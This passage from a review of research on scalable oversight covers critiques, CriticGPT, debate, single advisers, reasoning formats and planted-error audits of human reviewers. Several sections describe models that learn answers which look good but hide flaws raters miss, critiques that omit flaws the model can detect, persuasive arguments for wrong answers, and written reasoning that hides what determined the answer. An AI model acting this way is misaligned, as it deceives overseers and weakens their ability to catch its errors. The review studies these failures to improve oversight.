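The loss among skilled readers is less certain than it looks. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs between skill groups after examining the data, and identified the best readers by their results without CAD. Six people selected for unusually good results would probably do somewhat worse on another reading, with or without marks. The researchers consider this unlikely to matter, because readers' overall skill was not significantly related to the share of cancers they caught (p = 0.08). That is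 weak evidence, since the result only narrowly missed significance.

Skilled readers can still benefit from marks. In QE4PE, professional translators corrected more planted errors with highlights than without them. Skilled readers who compare every sentence with the source, as a translator's job requires, are less likely to miss an unmarked error than those who use the marks to decide where to look.

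## What this means for oversight that relies on people reading explanations

A translator can compare a marked word with the source sentence, but someone supervising an advanced AI may have nothing similar to check against, because the output may be a large program or an answer from a field they don't know. Scalable oversight is meant for such cases, and it matters for training as well as for review. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and the model learns to produce more of what they rate highly. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if raters check carelessly, a model may learn to write answers that look good but contain flaws the raters tend to miss.

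Several of the proposed methods give reviewers more AI-written text to read. These methods differ in what reviewers can check and what they must take on trust.

| Design | What the person reads | What they can check | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | A list of problems in the output | Whether each listed problem is real | That the list includes the serious problems |
| Single adviser (researchers call this consultancy) | A case for one answer | Contradictions, and facts they can look up | That the adviser has not left out the evidence against |
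| Debate | Two models arguing for opposite answers | Whether each side's claims survive the other's objections | That the debaters really oppose each other, and that the truth is easier to defend |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The steps that lead to an answer | Whether each step follows from the facts and earlier steps | That no important step is missing, and that the text reflects how the model reached its answer |

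### Critiques that point to a flaw

Critiques rest on the idea that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. In one task used by Saunders and colleagues, a model puts a long list of words in alphabetical order. If a critique is that "evolve" wrongly comes before "estimate", the reader needs to compare only those two words to confirm the mistake, but would have to read the whole list to know there are no others.

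In the main experiment, labellers read summaries of one aspect of a longer text and wrote down every fault they could find, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. People wrote some of the summaries and deliberately hid a flaw in each. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques.

The people who wrote these misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided labellers' criticisms to be valid, and 71% of the assisted labellers'. Because assisted labellers wrote more criticisms, the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The study gives no false alarm rate for sound summaries.

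The same model could write both the summaries and the critiques. Saunders and colleagues tested whether its critiques mentioned every flaw it could detect. They found that it was better at picking the weaker of two answers than at explaining what was wrong with an answer, and saw no clear sign that larger models closed this gap. A person who reads only the critiques therefore doesn't learn about every flaw the model can detect.

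McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a critic called CriticGPT from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from those rankings. Its comments are attached to quoted passages, so they resemble error highlights with reasons. In one example, CriticGPT pointed out that a symbolic link could get around a check on file locations, a weakness that nobody using HiLDe had fixed in a similar task.

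CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that assisted reviewers outperformed unaided ones 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

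Reviews that people wrote with CriticGPT's help were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. People often deleted its comments and less often added new ones. They mostly filtered what the model had found, much as developers did with GPT-4's comments in the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who worked without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the difference partly reflects which answers it selected and does not measure how much the critiques improved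 people's reading.

A critic that raises more points catches more bugs but also reports more that don't exist. OpenAI says it chose lower recall for the code reviewer it deployed because developers bypass noisy tools. It wants the expected benefit of each comment to outweigh the effort of checking it and the harm from a false alarm. That rule is sensible for a single comment, but if developers read code less carefully when the tool hasn't commented on it, they are also more likely to miss the bugs it leaves out.

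### Debates and single advisers

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find them unaided. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that the simple version of debate assumes both debaters will faithfully act as opponents.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, and those in the main debate group then read a debate and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words.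 In the single-adviser group, one copy argued for an assigned statement, which could be true or false, and answered the participant's questions.

| What people used | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
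| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because people in that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Even random changes of mind would have raised their average towards 50%. Judging from the percentages, the group seems to have had 92 people, too few for its final score of 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.17) or than the final score with a single adviser (p ≈ 0.25).

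The results are more encouraging when Carro and colleagues combine the separate judgements of people who had read the debates into votes. When groups discussed the question instead, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. After a debate, people were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold, so most cases would need some other form of review.

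*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% after debates and fell by 1.3% after advice from a single adviser. In Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier results, debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In the DeepMind experiments, a one-turn debate neither helped nor harmed raters.

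Weaker AI models are not a dependable substitute for human judges. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with games between AI players. Debate was the most successful of four oversight methods at a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

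A simpler design shows the person one argument for each answer before they question the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. After talking to the model, people who had seen both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had not. Neither group did better than the model's direct answers, which were right for three of each person's four questions (75%).

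When the model's answer was wrong, people who had seen both arguments did better (p < 0.001), although this comparison was not planned in advance. But overall, people's stated probabilities were less accurate with the arguments.

Across both groups, when the model was wrong, people overcame its answer in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from the model's replies. Questioning a model can therefore expose its errors, but it did so in only about a fifth of the 192 cases.

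### Reading the model's reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning gives people more to check than a bare answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether the format of the reasoning matters. Fifty people read GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Some solutions contained one planted error, and participants had to say whether there was a mistake and, if so, in which step.

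| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Steps from the most common answer in five attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

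Plain steps did best for both locating errors and avoiding false alarms, while the most popular format was among the worst. The false alarm figures are consistent with about 2 false alarms in 26 judgements for plain steps and 5 in 24 for the smaller questions, so that difference could easily be chance. The gap between plain steps and a plan in locating errors is much larger.

The experiment may also have made errors unusually easy to find. Each person saw the same problem in all six formats, with an error in only some of them, so they could spot errors by noticing that two solutions disagreed. For the factual problems, only two of the formats contained errors, which makes the averages harder to compare. Some kinds of structure may still help, since people using the interactive graph described earlier found more faulty steps than those reading ordinary text.

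Text length may also affect how well people catch errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge AI answers to 15 critical thinking questions. Seven answers were wrong. People recognised wrong answers about 25% of the time when the text was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. They recognised right answers 72%, 81% and 80% of the time, respectively.

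This is weak evidence for an ideal length. There were only seven wrong answers, split into three groups by length, so each group had just two or three. The questions also differed. The researchers did not set the lengths in advance, and even the longest text had only 150 words.

The errors changed only the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so each wrong answer contradicted its own explanation. Participants could have caught the error just by comparing the two, but they usually missed it in the short and long texts. Some noticed a "switch at the end".

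Even a reader who checks every step of an explanation learns only whether the written argument is sound. Lim and colleagues cite evidence that written reasoning can leave out what determined a model's answer. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

### An experiment in which explanations exposed errors

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions along with GPT-5's answers, four of which were wrong. Each group of 20 saw a different display. "Recovered" in the table means that a student chose the correct answer when the AI's was wrong.

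| What students saw with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

An explanation written by the system under review can help people find its errors. GPT-5 explained both its right and wrong answers, and students who saw these explanations corrected more of the wrong answers and followed more of the right ones. A general shift toward accepting or rejecting the AI's answers cannot produce both gains. These students were also the only group to beat the AI, which was right on 60% of the questions.

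The most likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each step of the explanation against the question and see where the argument goes wrong. But a self-contained question isn't enough, because in the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, written explanations of LSAT answers made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. GPT-5's explanations may have been clearer, or their flaws easier to see, but neither experiment tested that.

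The size of the effect is uncertain. Students with explanations corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers, and those with the answer alone corrected 22 of 80. A rough test gives p ≈ 0.008, but it treats the answers as independent even though each student gave four. The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, probably by mistake, so its own test does not settle the question. All the students also saw the same four wrong answers, and a different four might have had more convincing explanations.

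Cohen and colleagues did not find the same benefit with visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing picture in a pattern. People shown AI explanations recovered from only 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate for any display, though the differences between displays were not significant (p = 0.055). A verbal account of shapes may be harder to check than an argument about a text.

Even with explanations, reviewers failed to correct more than half of GPT-5's wrong answers on the LSAT questions. If those rates held for 1,000 answers with 50 errors, explanations would raise the number of errors corrected from about 14 to 24, leaving 26. That is a real improvement, but far from adequate where a single missed error could do serious harm.

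### Errors the model makes confidently

Marks based on a model's uncertainty miss false statements that the model gives a high probability, and better colours or thresholds cannot fix this. Cohen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers on the LSAT questions. Students who saw those probabilities were no more accurate than students who saw only the answer. In the break-even model, the marks cover almost none of these confident errors, so reviewers who read unmarked text less carefully catch fewer of them, with no gain to offset the loss.

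A written explanation can contain a visible mistake even when the model is confident in its wrong answer, as the LSAT result suggests. But the model may learn to write explanations that people accept even when the answer is wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested the effect of choosing the most persuasive of several arguments. With a single adviser, this helped wrong advisers more than right ones, and judges became less accurate. In debates, it made judges more accurate, because the side with the right answer also became more persuasive.

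A separate detector or a rival critic can catch errors the model makes confidently, because it need not share the model's blind spots. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and is confident about 60 of them. Its own marks of uncertainty can cover at most the other 40. Adding a separate detector that catches three quarters of the confident errors would leave 15 of those 60 unmarked. If the detector resembles the first model and catches only half, 30 would remain.

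The experiments give little evidence about which of these cases is more realistic. People inserted most of the bugs used to train CriticGPT, so these were not GPT-4's own mistakes. McAleese and colleagues also tested it on ChatGPT's natural errors, but only those that a human rater had already noticed. Neither set can show how well a critic finds natural errors that both the model and its human reviewers miss, which are the ones oversight most needs to catch.

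Having two models argue opposite sides can also help when the models are identical. A copy of Claude assigned to defend the true statement can bring up facts that the copy defending the false one leaves out. But neither copy can give the judge a decisive fact that the model lacks. A model from another developer, a test that runs the code, or a search of original documents would be a more independent check. None of the experiments described so far compared such checks on errors the first model made confidently.

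### Which proposals experiments have tested

| Proposal | Tested with people? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Show evidence before a verdict | Evidence without a verdict, yes; evidence followed later by a verdict, no | In the work by Jain and colleagues, evidence helped at first without causing over-reliance |
| Ask for an unaided judgement first | Yes, on X-rays | People missed fewer cancers when marks came later |
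| Take marks from a separate model | Yes, but not specifically on confident errors | Translators corrected more planted errors, but no more than with the model's own doubt marks |
| Plant errors to measure reviewers | As a research method, yes; as a routine check at work, no | Gives a detection rate for known errors |
| Report results for wrong outputs separately | This is a way of analysing results | Reveals harm that overall accuracy can hide |

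Judging a question unaided first seems to help people resist bad advice mainly when they have some grounds for their own answer. Everyone in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues guessed first, but they were right only 55% of the time. After they talked to the model, the average probability they gave to its answer rose from 53% to 81%. In an experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that people switched to a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own answer and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped the first judgement.

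In the same puzzle experiment, 27 students had an accuracy of 37.0% when answering alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence significantly but not their accuracy. Showing the explanation before the AI's answer might work better, but the experiment did not include that order.

An organisation could plant errors to measure whether its reviewers still catch mistakes after months of mostly sound output. It would need to plant many to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the measured detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 200 planted errors, the uncertainty falls to about 7 points either way. The organisation would also have to include items without errors to measure how often reviewers flag sound text by mistake.

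The planted errors must also resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural errors in their tests, so a detection rate based on such bugs could make reviewers look worse than they are. Planted errors that are too easy would make reviewers look better than they are. An organisation could reduce this problem by reusing real errors that it discovered only later, although this would still leave out errors nobody has found.

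Reporting results separately for wrong outputs takes little effort and can change which display looks best. With visual puzzles, people who saw AI explanations followed 84.2% of the right answers, compared with 75.8% for those who saw probabilities. But they recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for the probability group. Although the difference in recovery could be due to chance, a team that recorded only agreement with right answers would have preferred the explanations and never checked how people handled wrong ones.
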